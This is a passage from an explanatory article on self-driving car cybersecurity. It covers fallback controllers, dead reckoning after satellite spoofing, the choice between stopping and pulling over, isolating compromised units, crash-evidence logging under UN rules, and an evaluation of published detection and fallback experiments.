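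This design protects against bugs and malware in the complex controller, because the decision program can detect a dangerous command without identifying its cause. It does not protect against a false input that both controllers share. If an attacker erases a pedestrian from the LiDAR data, the decision program will calculate that the road is clear and will not switch to the simple controller. If a spoofer shifts the car's estimated position, a simple lane-keeping controller will steer out of the lane just as the complex one would.

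The simple controller and the decision program therefore need their own source of data, such as a separate radar, and their own hardware, like the command detector proposed for the RAVEN II. But a basic radar may mistake an overhead sign for an obstacle, causing the car to stop unnecessarily. An attacker could also deliberately trigger the switch to the simple controller, so that controller has to be safe to use in traffic and not only as a last resort.

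### Driving on inertial sensors alone

Once a car detects satellite spoofing, it can ignore the satellite position and work out its movement from its inertial sensors, a method called dead reckoning. If LiDAR matching is also unreliable, the estimated position drifts, as it does in a drone without GPS. With a constant sideways acceleration error of 0.05 m/s², the position error after six seconds is:

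½ × 0.05 × 6² = 0.9 metres

On the local roads in the FusionRipper study, a sideways deviation of 90 centimetres was enough to take a car off the road. A car relying on an accelerometer alone would touch the lane line sooner, after about 3.5 seconds. A real car will often stay in its lane longer, because it can also use its wheel speeds and steering angle and may already have estimated much of the accelerometer's constant error.

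It could also do worse, because the attacker may have moved the position estimate before the car detected the attack. If the estimate was already 70 centimetres out, the error would reach 90 centimetres in less than 3 seconds. The car can reduce this error by starting from a position estimate it saved before the attack and adding the inertial readings recorded since. If the attack began two seconds earlier, the recalculated position would be only 10 centimetres out, which would leave four seconds before the error reached 90.

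This works only if the car detects the attack quickly and can determine when it began. Recalculating 30 seconds of movement with the same sensor error would put the estimated position off by 22.5 metres. FusionRipper took about half a minute on average, so if the car detects an attack late, it needs another source of position, such as a camera that measures the lane markings.

### Continuing, stopping or pulling over

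The table compares the car's choices under the same sensor error. The car starts at 12 metres per second with a correct position and then relies only on dead reckoning. The time for pulling over is an assumption.

| Response | Time needed | Sideways error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in lane, braking at 6 m/s² | 2 s | 10 cm |
| Stop in lane, braking at 3 m/s² | 4 s | 40 cm |
| Pull over | 10 s | 2.5 m |
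| Continue for a minute | 60 s | 90 m |

Continuing makes sense only if the car has reliable position data. If the camera can measure the lane markings and the LiDAR can detect obstacles, the car can slow down and drive on without satellite positioning, perhaps to the next exit. Pulling over also requires reliable data about the road edge and anyone beside or under the car. If the car lacks the data to do either, stopping in the lane is probably the least bad choice on a slow street, though it can block an ambulance or expose passengers to traffic.

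On a motorway, a car travelling at 30 metres per second takes 10 seconds to stop if it brakes at 3 m/s². Its sideways error would reach 2.5 metres in that time, more than the 1.9 metres that would take it off a highway in the FusionRipper study. Braking at 6 m/s² takes 5 seconds and limits the error to about 60 centimetres, but gives the driver behind less time to react. The car therefore needs good inertial sensors and a camera that can follow the lane markings to stop safely, even if it rarely needs them in normal driving.

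The new UN rules call the final state a "mitigated risk condition", according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT. If a car depends on a person to take over and that person does not respond, the car must reach this state by itself. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the drafters changed the fallback requirements as late as June 2026.

### Isolating a part the car still needs

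The usual response to a compromised computer on an office network is to disconnect it, but in a moving car that computer may control the steering. If it took two seconds to restart, a car moving at 20 metres per second would travel 40 metres without steering.

The safest order is to start the backup, check that it is controlling the car and then disconnect the compromised unit. This gives the intruder a little more time, but the steering motor can limit what the intruder does by blocking sharp movements at high speed, as long as it gets the speed from a source the intruder does not control. If there is no backup, the car may have to keep using the compromised unit within those limits until it stops.

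Designers also have to prevent attackers from exploiting isolation to disable healthy units. An intruder who can make a healthy brake unit look compromised could cause the car to disconnect it, much as the error-counting rule on a car's internal network can force a working unit offline. One answer is for the car to limit a unit's commands after a weak warning and disconnect the unit only on stronger evidence, such as altered software.

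Restoring trusted software can return a unit to service after only a brief disconnection. But the restored software still has the flaw that let the intruder in, and the intruder may still have access to another part of the car. The car can then finish a short journey safely, but it should not start another until somebody has found out how the intruder got in.

### Evidence for investigators

After a crash, investigators need to know what each component received and sent. If the camera recorded an empty road but the planner was told of an obstacle, something changed or misread the data in between. If the planner commanded gentle braking but the brake unit received a command for full braking, the fault or intrusion was between the two. The records need a common clock, since a difference of half a second could make a cause look like an effect.

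Some evidence from outside the car can separate an attack from a fault. If several cars lost satellite signals in the same street at the same time, a broken receiver is an unlikely cause. A changed software file suggests tampering, although a failed update can also cause this. Authentication records can show which unit's key signed a message, but an intruder may have used that key.

UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to log data that helps detect attacks, and to enable analysis of attempted and successful ones. They must also respect drivers' privacy when monitoring vehicle data. The automated-driving rules add a recorder for safety-relevant events. In April 2026, a working group agreed to make camera images mandatory from 7 seconds before to 7 seconds after a triggering event, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

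Fourteen seconds of images would help investigate a crash like the one in Tempe, where the sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. But a recording that short could miss the start of a spoofing attack that took half a minute. A car could keep a longer record of data that takes up less space, such as position estimates, signal strengths and rejected readings. It could save this record after an unexplained stop as well as after a crash, because a failed attack may be the only warning before a successful one.

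An intruder who controls the main computer may erase or rewrite its logs. A separate recorder that accepts new entries but blocks changes to old ones would make that harder. It would still record sensor data that was falsified before reaching it, so investigators would need records from more than one sensor.

Manufacturers also need to report attacks that don't end in crashes. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would widen the description of reportable incidents from the compromise of a safety-relevant control unit to any identified cybersecurity threat to such a unit. These reports could reveal a pattern across several manufacturers' cars, but only if manufacturers can recognise an attack.

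### Tests of detection and fallback

Tsai and colleagues tested two defences on a small self-driving research car. One detects unusual behaviour, and the other detects altered software and switches to a trusted backup. Their full design would also use different kinds of sensor and regularly change the software's configuration to make it less predictable, but they did not test those parts.

In the first experiment, the researchers shone a laser at the car's depth camera, which made obstacles harder to detect. They trained seven programs to recognise the attack, using 88,976 samples of driving data. The best program classified 83.8 per cent of samples correctly and detected 89.4 per cent of the attack samples.

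The researchers report that, with a different alarm setting, the same program missed none of 13,902 attack samples and wrongly flagged 155 of 3,893 normal ones. The perfect detection rate is doubtful because this test group had more than three times as many attack samples as normal ones. The two classes were almost equal in the full data, and the method was supposed to keep them equal in every test group. Even if the result holds, a false-alarm rate of 4 per cent means about one false alarm every 2.5 seconds for a car that checks ten samples a second. The researchers report how well the program detected the attack but not how the car drove afterwards.

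The second experiment did include a fallback. The researchers changed the settings or the neural network that the car used to recognise objects. The car regularly calculated a hash, a short code that changes if a file changes, and compared it with a trusted value. If they differed, the car switched to a backup perception program and restored the original files. It detected every change at speeds from 0.5 to 1.75 metres per second, with five tampering events in each condition.

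In one run, the car detected the change in 0.03 seconds and restored the files 0.002 seconds later. Those times may not be typical, because the researchers set the checks to run every one, three or five seconds. If someone changes a file just after a check, the car may not detect it until the next check, up to five seconds later. A full-sized car at 12 metres per second could travel 60 metres in that time.

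In another run, the researchers altered the software after 10 seconds, and the car still stopped correctly at a stop sign 10 seconds later. It was travelling at about 0.33 metres per second, which they compare to 12 km/h in a full-sized car. This is good evidence that a car can replace a damaged perception program without an emergency stop, at least when it is moving slowly and the rest of its software is sound.

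A hash check would not detect a laser aimed at the camera, because the laser changes no files. It could also miss malware that alters images in memory, as RoboTack was designed to do. The behaviour detector might catch some of those attacks, which is a reason to use both, but the researchers tested them separately. Curran and colleagues found that defences in sensor-attack research also often get little testing, and that new attacks soon defeat them.

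A harder test would begin with an ordinary problem, such as a dirty lens or poor satellite reception, and let an attacker who knows both defences choose when to strike. It would also have to record where the car stopped and what was behind it.
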